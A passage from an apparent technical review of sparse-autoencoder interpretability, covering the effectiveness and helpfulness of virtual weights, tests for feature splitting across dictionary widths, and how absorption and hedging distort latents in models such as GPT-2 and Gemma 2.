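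Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p is the model's probability for each token, and the average runs over the data. For a weight u from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, this becomes

$$\tfrac12\, u^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Suppose two weights have the same source, which is active with value 1 on 1% of tokens. One weight is 2 and promotes a token whose probability is then 0.5, so its effectiveness is 0.005. The other is 5 and promotes a token whose probability is only 0.0001, because other paths lower it. Its effectiveness is about 0.0000125, which is 400 times lower although the weight is larger. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is like the second one, with about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than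 "E" does.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when we remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token, raising its probability to 0.5. Removing the weight would raise the loss by 1.43 when that token comes next and lower it by 0.57 when another token does, so the weight is helpful on average if the token comes next more than 28% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so determining even the sign of the score can take a huge amount of data.

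Effectiveness was calculated for all 331 million weights, using 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation for weights that do not lead directly to a logit, so it was estimated for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

### How many weights are interference

In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, about 40% had negative average helpfulness, and 12.7% were dead. Many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The helpful weights' scores added up to about 13 times the total for the harmful ones.

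When weights are sorted by effectiveness, those at the bottom have almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle are a mix of helpful and harmful, and all those sampled at the top were helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. There is no natural gap between effective and ineffective weights, so anyone using a cut-off has to choose where to put it.

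Large virtual weights can belong to any of these groups. One latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which makes sense. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the effective ones.

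A third latent fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these are misleading because the position signal that arrives through attention almost exactly cancels the direct one. The most effective weights come from line breaks and other whitespace tokens. Attention activates the latent when the text looks like code, and negative weights keep it off on other kinds of whitespace. The weight from the line-break token is small, so it would rank low in a list sorted by size.

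Turner and colleagues also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The model's loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by size raised the loss much more. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1%, which is close to the original number, performance was significantly worse.

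Better scores might reduce this number, but perhaps not by enough. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. These figures come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and nobody has tested a model that keeps only those weights.

### Testing a weight in practice

A researcher who wants to claim that one feature affects another through a virtual weight should not rely on the weight's size. A reasonable procedure is:

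1. Say which features or latents the weights connect, and keep the reconstruction error separate.
2. Calculate the effectiveness of every weight under consideration on data that resembles the inputs the claim is about.
3. For the weights that the claim depends on, measure helpfulness too, with a confidence interval.
4. Remove all the discarded weights together and measure the loss on new text, since effects can combine.

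The attribution scores that take little compute are a fallback for larger models, but they can miss inhibition. A score that counts only inputs where the target latent is active leaves out the inputs where a negative weight keeps the target inactive, which is when that weight matters most. Turner and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the latent's activation without the weight. Their method does not scale well to frontier models because the number of possible weights grows with the square of the number of latents, so ten million latents have 100 trillion possible pairs.

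Both scores also depend on the data, as descriptions of neurons do. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a weight that does nothing on typical text could still matter on these inputs. They think alignment researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights for many purposes, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

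The number of real weights depends on which units the weights connect. Turner and colleagues suspect that their model looks dense partly because they described it in terms of individual tokens and imperfect latents. For example, if many tokens affect the output only through their part of speech, a few weights between parts of speech could replace thousands between tokens. Conversely, if a wider transcoder replaced one latent with three more specific ones, one helpful weight could become three even though the network hadn't changed.

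## Detecting feature splitting by changing the dictionary size

To find out whether a latent splits, researchers train autoencoders of several widths on the same activations and compare their latents. The term "feature splitting" comes from Bricken and colleagues, who did this for the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer. Latents for the same topic formed clusters, which were larger in larger dictionaries.

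### One base64 latent becomes three

Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=". The 512-latent dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

Of the three, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The two predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicts digit tokens much less strongly. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. A single-digit token therefore can't be followed by another digit, so distinguishing digits from letters helps the network predict the next token even in a random string.

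The third latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. After noticing this, the researchers decoded the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. Only the third latent's passages contained readable text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, so they are less likely to have read it into the data.

Splitting also explains some puzzling latents in small dictionaries that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The network can learn what usually follows "P" without its MLP, so a latent for "P" alone would serve no purpose. Small dictionaries apparently merge what larger ones represent as many "P" latents, each with its own context and effect on the output.

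### Why the splits do not form a tree

Bricken and colleagues traced three latents for technical writing from their smallest dictionary into the larger ones. They found that latents at one dictionary size both split and merged to form the latents at the next. A narrow latent can therefore descend from more than one broad latent, so splitting is not simply repeated subdivision.

This makes sense if the dictionary can sort the same tokens in more than one way. The wider dictionaries separate technical writing by subject, and they also separate "the" from "a", because slightly different nouns follow each. Suppose a small dictionary had one latent for "the" in technical prose and another for machine learning. A latent for "the" in machine-learning text would then be a special case of both, just as "blue square" is a special case of "blue" and of "square".

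Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the exact width would matter less, since a small dictionary would represent roughly the same content in less detail. But a wide enough dictionary does not necessarily find the right features. In the earlier test with known directions, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the dictionaries had exactly one latent per feature. When some features fired thousands of times as often as others, three of the four architectures recovered only 7% to 9% of all features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, though it had done almost perfectly when all features were equally common.

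### Comparing dictionaries of two widths

The dictionaries should differ only in width. In particular, L0 should stay about the same, because sparser dictionaries split more, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption*. The nominal width can also overstate how many latents are in use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

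The next step is to link each latent in the wider dictionary to its possible parents in the narrower one. One measure is the cosine between their decoder directions, which needs no data. The other, which Bricken and colleagues used, is masked cosine similarity. It compares the activations of two latents on only those tokens where one of them fires, repeats this for the tokens where the other fires, and keeps the larger result:

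$$\max_{S \in \{S_i,\, S_j\}} \frac{\sum_{t\in S} z_i(t)\, z_j(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in S} z_i(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t\in S} z_j(t)^2}}$$

Here S_i is the set of tokens on which latent i fires, and z_i(t) is its activation on token t. Suppose a broad latent fires with constant strength on 100 tokens and a narrow one does so on four of them. The cosine between their activations is 0.2 over all tokens but 1 over the narrow latent's four. The masked similarity is therefore 1, so the narrow latent isn't penalised for firing on fewer tokens. Bricken and colleagues linked two latents when their masked similarity exceeded about 0.4.

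The same property produces false parents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a related score, the share of a narrow latent's tokens on which the broad one also fires. One latent with no discernible meaning fired on 20% of all tokens, and most ordinary latents they could interpret counted as its children. A latent for times of day and days of the week was counted as the parent of a latent that fires on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words. Masked cosine similarity can produce the same error, since a cosine ignores how weak an activation is. Cao and colleagues therefore also train a linear probe to detect when the narrow latent fires and require the decoder directions of both latents to align with the probe, a test the political latent fails.

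After linking the latents, the researcher checks whether the narrow ones jointly cover the broad one by measuring the share of the broad latent's tokens on which at least one narrow latent fires, and the share of the narrow latents' firings that occur on tokens where the broad latent doesn't fire. The three base64 latents together seemed to cover the original. Gaps in coverage could have other causes, such as absorption by latents for individual words.

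Finally, the narrow latents should have different effects on the network's output. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest of the three dictionaries, a narrower latent for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

Comparing latents by their weights to the output tokens is unreliable. Bricken and colleagues compared latents for Arabic script from two separately trained transformers. The latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their output weights had a correlation of only 0.23, because most of the weights were to tokens that were implausible anyway. A better measure multiplies the latent's activation on each token by its weight to the token that actually comes next. In a deeper network, the equivalent is to remove each latent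 in turn and record which predictions get worse.

### A test for a known concept

If the concept has labels, there is a more direct test. Chanin and colleagues took the first letter of a word as their concept and ran it on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The test works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
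2. Keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on those alone. This is a k-sparse probe.
3. Score it on held-out words by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).
4. Raise k by one. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count the extra latent as part of a split.

In one dictionary for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, the score for "L" jumped when k went from 1 to 2. One of the two latents fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". For "N", adding latents barely changed the score.

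As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 test words have some property. A wide dictionary has four latents that fire on 50, 30, 15 and 3 of these words. No word activates more than one of the four, and none of them fire on words without the property. A narrow dictionary has one latent that fires on 89 of the 100 words.

| Latents in the probe | F1, narrow dictionary (invented) | F1, wide dictionary (invented) | Rise in the wide dictionary |
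|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.942 | 0.667 | |
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.974 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 0.990 | 0.016 |

The second and third latents pass the threshold, so the wide dictionary has split the concept three ways, while the narrow one has not split it. The fourth latent is just as specific as the others but doesn't count, because it covers only three words. Once recall is close to 1, a new latent has to cover about 6% of the cases to raise F1 by 0.03, so the test misses rare parts of a split.

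It can also count things that aren't splits. A second latent might raise F1 by cancelling the first one's false positives, since a probe can give it a negative weight. And a jump in F1 within one dictionary shows only that several latents share the concept. We can conclude that a latent split only if the narrower dictionary had a single latent for the concept, as in the invented example.

Chanin and colleagues do not think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem. Someone studying capital letters would prefer the two "L" latents, and someone studying spelling would probably prefer one.

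### Telling new information from refinement

Some latents in a wide dictionary come from splitting a latent in a smaller one, but many do not. Templeton and colleagues found a "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of one million latents that split into two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the same region of the smallest one.

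A small dictionary may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. They also found that a dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a concept that occurs more often, and that the chance passes 50% when the concept's frequency is a little below one divided by the number of live latents. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to reach that point.

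Stitching directly tests whether a latent adds information. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask used dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They added each latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent brings new information and rise if the smaller dictionary already has that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. For example, if an activation contains 2 units of "blue" and the existing latent supplies 1.9, adding an identical latent brings the total to 3.8, and the squared error grows from 0.01 to 3.24.

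They then compared the result with each latent's highest decoder cosine to any latent in the smaller dictionary:

| Highest cosine | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Leask and colleagues call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents. The evidence for the novel group is good. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the small dictionary, with cosine similarities of 0.35 or less, are for words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect". The small dictionary's error is also especially high where the "make sure" latent fires. The evidence for the reconstruction group is more mixed, since nearly a third of its latents lowered the error. The table lists 43% of the larger dictionary's latents as novel, but the post's summary gives 35%.

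Adding all 657 novel latents cut the small dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% below the small one's, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement. This is good evidence that the small dictionary left things out. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the extra latents also raise L0, and any dictionary reconstructs better with more active latents. Bussmann and Leask built a stitched dictionary of 10,485 latents with an L0 of about 110, while an ordinary dictionary of 12,288 latents had an L0 of 44.

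Reconstruction latents have to replace their parents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole. Most individual swaps lowered L0 but raised the error, as we would expect if these latents mainly describe the same information more sparsely. Some groups contain a latent with several parents, so the complex parent-child relations seen in the mathematics latents also occur outside one-layer models.

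### Splitting the latents themselves

If a narrow latent combines several broader ones, we should be able to decompose it into them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. Their GPT-2 dictionary had 49,152 directions, and the meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. About four meta-latents were active for each direction.

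The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, puzzlingly, Californian cities. To test these interpretations, Leask and colleagues showed a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

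Used four at a time, the meta-latents explain 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest matches from that dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So the narrow latents seem to be built partly from broader ones.

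The other 45% of the variance could be information specific to each latent. The Einstein latent may well contain something about Einstein that no mixture of "scientist" and "German" captures. Shi and colleagues also object that a meta-SAE reconstructs weights without using activations or interventions. Decomposing the Einstein direction therefore doesn't establish that the network itself builds "Einstein" out of those parts.

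### Thresholds

Researchers chose all the cut-offs in these tests by inspection. Bricken and colleagues used 0.4 for masked similarity, which kept their graph small enough to read. Chanin and colleagues set their F1 threshold at 0.03 after seeing splits that raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Bussmann and Leask call their cut-off of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and when Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching on Gemma Scope dictionaries, the best cut-off was 0.4.

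A fixed cosine threshold also treats splits of different sizes differently. Suppose a broad latent's direction is the average of k narrow directions of length 1, and any two of these have a cosine of c. The broad latent's cosine with each narrow one is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,c}{k}}$$

If the narrow directions are at right angles and the broad direction is their average, its cosine with each of them is 0.71 for a split into two, 0.58 for three and 0.38 for seven. Only the first would pass a threshold of 0.7. Bussmann and Leask report a split into seven, in which a weekday latent in the smallest GPT-2 dictionary lies close to the average of the latents for the seven days in a much larger one. For the weekday latent to pass the threshold with each day latent, the day latents would need cosines of about 0.41 with one another.

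A cosine threshold can also count a latent as novel when it only combines existing ones. If the parent latents are at right angles, a "blue square" latent that mixes two of them equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each and just counts as a reconstruction latent. A "large blue square" latent that mixes three equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel. Studies should therefore report the full distribution of cosines, or at least the counts at several thresholds. The change in reconstruction error is also a useful check because it doesn't depend on the cosine.

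### Seeds and repeated measurements

Two dictionaries of the same width also differ if they are trained from different random starting weights. Leask and colleagues compared two such dictionaries and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match above 0.7 in the other. The remaining 6% would have counted as novel even though the width had not changed. Between widths of 768 and 1,536, 43% of latents counted as novel, so different starting weights can't explain most of them, though they could easily explain any single example.

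Some latents are also more likely than others to reappear in an independent run. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, estimated this likelihood for each latent. Latents that reappear carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The rest mostly respond to rare surface patterns, though together they may occupy a subspace that does recur. To claim that a particular latent splits, a researcher should therefore find the broad latent in several narrow dictionaries and the same parts in several wide ones, all trained from independent starting points.

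Scores also vary when the dictionary stays the same. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes five runs of each test in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, on a single Gemma Scope dictionary. The score for probing with five latents varied by 0.3% or less, so a difference of about 0.01 between two single runs is meaningful. Targeted probe perturbation, another test, removes the latents for one concept and checks whether only that concept becomes harder to detect. When it removed only a few latents, its score varied by 16% to 39%, so a difference between two single runs is mostly noise.

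The probing figure is an average over many concepts, so the F1 for one letter will be noisier. In the invented example, five words out of 100 would lift F1 from 0.889 past the threshold.

### Frozen random dictionaries

A more basic worry is that a dictionary could do well on these tests without having learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by preventing part of the autoencoder from learning. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three controls:

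- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, where the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random.

Their headline comparison sets the controls against fully trained dictionaries at 0.87 to 0.90 on how well written descriptions predict a latent's firing, 0.69 to 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 to 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test moves latent values from one word to another, for example so that the network places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. These figures come from different controls, however, and no single control matches the trained dictionary on everything. For the BatchTopK architecture with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds are:

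| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature, which may be why the soft-frozen decoder does well at causal editing while the frozen decoder does not. Shi and colleagues also point to a test of how the network predicts which of two people a sentence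 should name next, where a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

The probing results are harder to dismiss. The best single latent in a dictionary with a completely random decoder detects a concept nearly as well as the best latent in a trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance. The same concern applies to the k-sparse test for splitting, which also picks the best few latents out of thousands.

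Korznikov and colleagues did not test for splitting, but their control is easy to adapt. A researcher could train frozen-decoder dictionaries at both widths and run the k-sparse test on them too. If concepts appear to split about as often in these dictionaries as in the trained ones, the test is mostly detecting that the larger dictionary has more latents to choose from. Links based on decoder cosine are less likely to arise by chance, because even the closest of 73,728 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given latent.

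## Finding out why a latent has split

A wider dictionary can replace one latent with several for different reasons. The network may have many similar fine features that the smaller dictionary had to merge, in which case the wider dictionary describes the network better. Or the network may have only the broad features, and the training objective rewards the autoencoder for building narrower latents that the network doesn't use. In that case, the wider dictionary describes the network worse.

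### Fine features or composite latents

Bricken and colleagues favoured the first explanation, conjecturing that small dictionaries summarise a larger, ideal set of features. Their base64 latents support this, since one of the three picked out a real distinction that nobody had looked for. Elhage and colleagues' toy models also make it plausible, because they placed correlated features close together, where a small dictionary could easily merge them.

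The second explanation is usually that the autoencoder has composed features, learning a latent for a combination of them, like the earlier "blue square" latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) credits Till with the argument that autoencoders may create such latents because doing so increases sparsity. Cao and colleagues also cite Anders and colleagues (2024), who found composed latents in small toy models. Leask and colleagues' decomposition of the "Einstein" latent suggests that something similar happens with language models.

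A composite latent lowers the L1 penalty, but it also takes up a place in the dictionary that could go to a feature with no latent. Suppose every feature has value 1, all directions are at right angles, and λ is 0.2. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss, as squared error, each time it appears. With its own latent, it adds at least 0.19, so the latent reduces the loss by up to 0.81. When "blue" and "square" appear together, they add at least 0.38 with separate latents and 0.27 with a composite, a difference of 0.11. The composite is the better use of a place only if blue squares are more than about 7.6 times as common as the missing feature. Word frequencies differ by factors of thousands, so a dictionary could well have latents for common combinations but none for some rare features.

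We can tell the two explanations apart by removing the parents' directions from the narrow latent's direction and testing whether the remainder affects the network's output. If "blue square" is only a composite, its direction lies in the plane of "blue" and "square", and nothing useful remains. If the network has a separate feature for blue squares, removing the remainder should change the output. Leask and colleagues' meta-latents explained only part of the narrow latents' directions, so either explanation is still possible. Even a pure composite could correspond to something real in a later layer, where a neuron might fire only when both parents are present.

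### Splitting with no finer structure

A dictionary can also split when the data contain neither fine features nor combinations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) showed this with artificial data in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Each point is one of two centres, μ or −μ, chosen with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The centres are 2 units from the origin, so we can identify a point's centre about 98% of the time. The natural description has two latents, one pointing at each centre.

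They compared the best dictionary of this kind with one whose 1,000 directions were random draws from the data. They tuned only the random dictionary's overall scale. The random dictionary still had a lower total loss at every value of λ they tried, up to the point where the two ideal latents fired on fewer than 2% of points. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain the result. Wide autoencoders that they trained on these data also ended up with many active latents.

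The noise accounts for this. A point's squared length averages 104, of which 100 comes from the noise. Two latents that lie along one line can reconstruct only a point's component along that line, which leaves an error of at least 99. A thousand latents pointing in all directions can reconstruct some of the rest. The loss weights errors in the noise as heavily as errors in the choice of centre, so splitting lowers it even though the split latents mean nothing.

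Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, although real activations are not two round clouds of noise. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Among other things, the model represents whether the name it should predict came first or second. In the queries of one attention head, autoencoders trained on such sentences consistently spread this binary attribute over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common, and the sets mostly did not overlap.

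The autoencoders could have put those latents to better use by representing the repeated name ("John" in the example), which the same queries also encode. Across a wide range of widths and penalties, they never found reasonably accurate latents for more than 22 of the 216 names in that role.

The position latents resembled each other across random seeds and training sets more than chance would predict, so they are not only an accident of training. Makelov and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may not have failed, since the sparsest description of the activations might not include the binary attribute. To investigate the split, one could replace the variation within each position class with Gaussian noise of the same covariance and retrain the autoencoder. If about as many latents appeared, the original split would be weak evidence of finer features.

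### How absorption lowers the penalty

Composition combines features that can also occur separately. Absorption happens when one feature implies another, as "this is the word *short*" implies "this word starts with S". The general latent then fails to fire in some of the cases it should cover, and a more specific latent supplies the general latent's contribution in those cases.

Chanin and colleagues give a short proof that an L1 penalty rewards this. Let w_1 and w_2 be feature directions of length 1 at right angles, and let each feature have value 1 when present. Feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1. Both are present with probability p_11, and feature 1 is present alone with probability p_10. The autoencoder has one latent for each feature, no biases, and a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of w_1 moves into the second latent's decoder:

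$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad e_2 = w_2, \qquad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

| Activation h | z_1 | z_2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 1 | 0 | w_1 |
| w_1 + w_2 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w_1 + (w_2 + δw_1) = w_1 + w_2 |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average sum of latent activations, which the L1 penalty multiplies by λ, is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

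Full absorption lowers the expected sparsity penalty from 2p_11 + p_10 to p_11 + p_10, where p_11 is the probability that features 1 and 2 are both present and p_10 is the probability that only feature 1 is present. For p_11 = 0.1 and p_10 = 0.2, the penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.30. At full absorption (δ = 1), the first latent fires for feature 1 except when feature 2 is present.

The proof lets the second decoder direction grow from length 1 to length 1.41, but most autoencoders hold this length at 1. The second latent's activation then has to rise to √(1 + δ²), and the sum becomes

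$$p_{10} + p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

This still falls as δ rises, and reaches 0.34 at δ = 1. So the constraint reduces the incentive to about three-fifths of its original size. TopK autoencoders have a similar incentive, because full absorption leaves one latent active instead of two.

The proof covers only this one family of weights, but training produced the same solution in a toy model. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four features when they were independent, but when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, the latent for feature 1 stopped firing when feature 2 was present. The autoencoder had enough latents for every feature, so absorption does not require a shortage of latents.

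Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 1 varied, its latent still fired alongside feature 2, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. In another run, feature 2 appeared without feature 1 in 5% of its occurrences, and the latent's activation dropped only to 0.67. Checking only whether the latent fires would miss both cases.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

One Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short" with a leading space, although a linear probe detects its first letter and the model can spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead.

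The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on this token it is about five times as active as the main latent usually is, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero while the model named the first letter of the word. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect, which disappeared when they first removed the probe direction from its decoder. This is good causal evidence that the "short" latent carries the information about S, even though a cosine threshold of 0.4 or 0.7 would miss the connection.

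The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. The candidates are words where the probe is right and none of the concept's main latents fire. The next step is to find, for each candidate, the latent whose removal most harms the model's spelling of the word. The word counts as a case of absorption if that latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger, in logits, than the next latent's.

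The cosine condition is weak, since about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass it, so the test relies mainly on the size of the effect. It misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorption, so it probably underestimates the absorption rate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later token. The test covers only first letters, which may not be typical of the concepts researchers care about.

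Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Raising L0 to reduce absorption also makes the first-letter latents fire on more words that start with other letters.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the SAEBench absorption test on dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They used Batch TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents per batch instead of per input, with an average of 100 active per input. The absorption rate at layer 12 was 19%. At the same sparsity, it was 15% at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B but only 0.7% at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, so the rate in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another.

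### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption can occur when both features have latents, while hedging occurs when only one does. In hedging, the one latent can lower the reconstruction error by mixing in some of the feature that has no latent.

Suppose an autoencoder for the same two features has no bias and only one latent, whose encoder weights equal its decoder direction. If that direction is w_1, the latent reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and misses feature 2, so the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction, about 0.92w_1 + 0.38w_2, lowers the error to 0.059, but the latent then mixes the two features.

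The feature-hedging experiments by Chanin and colleagues agree with this calculation. In their toy model, feature 1 is present 25% of the time and feature 2 appears in a fifth of those cases. The calculation gives a ratio of w_2 to w_1 of about 0.24, and the ratio in their trained latent was about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the mixed latent fires no more often than a clean one.

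Hedging can also occur when two features are correlated but neither strictly implies the other. If the features tend to occur together, a weak penalty allows hedging, but a strong one can prevent it. If each feature is less likely when the other is present, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature at any penalty strength. When the autoencoder had a latent for each feature, it recovered both features correctly in both cases.

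A broad latent in a narrow dictionary may be a mixture produced by hedging. When the dictionary gets wider, the mixture separates, and a researcher may report that a general feature has split even though the network never had that feature.

To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continue training it. For comparison, they also continue training a copy without the added latents on the same text. If an original latent was hedging, its decoder direction should lose some of its component along the new latents' directions. The measure uses only decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. It compares how much of the change in the original decoder directions lies along the new latents' directions with how much 64 random directions would capture.

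On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. The result at large widths is a little less certain than the trend, because the random baseline could make some ordinary drift look like hedging. Trained latents tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, unlike the random directions used for the baseline.

One case they looked at by hand is easy to understand. They added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

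### Why Matryoshka autoencoders trade one problem for the other

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are the best-known remedy for absorption. They divide the dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on. Each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss sums the errors of all the groups.

In the running example, suppose the inner group contains only the latent for feature 1. Under full absorption, that latent does not fire when both features are present, so the inner group reconstructs nothing in those cases and its average error rises from 0.10 to 0.20. With λ = 0.2, absorption lowers the two groups' combined penalties by only about 0.03, so it no longer reduces the total loss.

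But the inner group is also a narrow dictionary, so its reconstruction error is lowest when a latent uses the mixed direction from the hedging calculation. Requiring a narrow group to reconstruct activations on its own therefore discourages absorption but encourages hedging.

Absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by changing how much the inner groups count in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both an ordinary autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on several tests, including probing and splitting. A single weight can't always balance the two problems for every parent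 and child, so both remain to some extent.

### Two remedies from 2026

C2R, the method of Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds a term proportional to

$$\rho^2\,(\lVert Z_i\rVert + \lVert Z_j\rVert)$$

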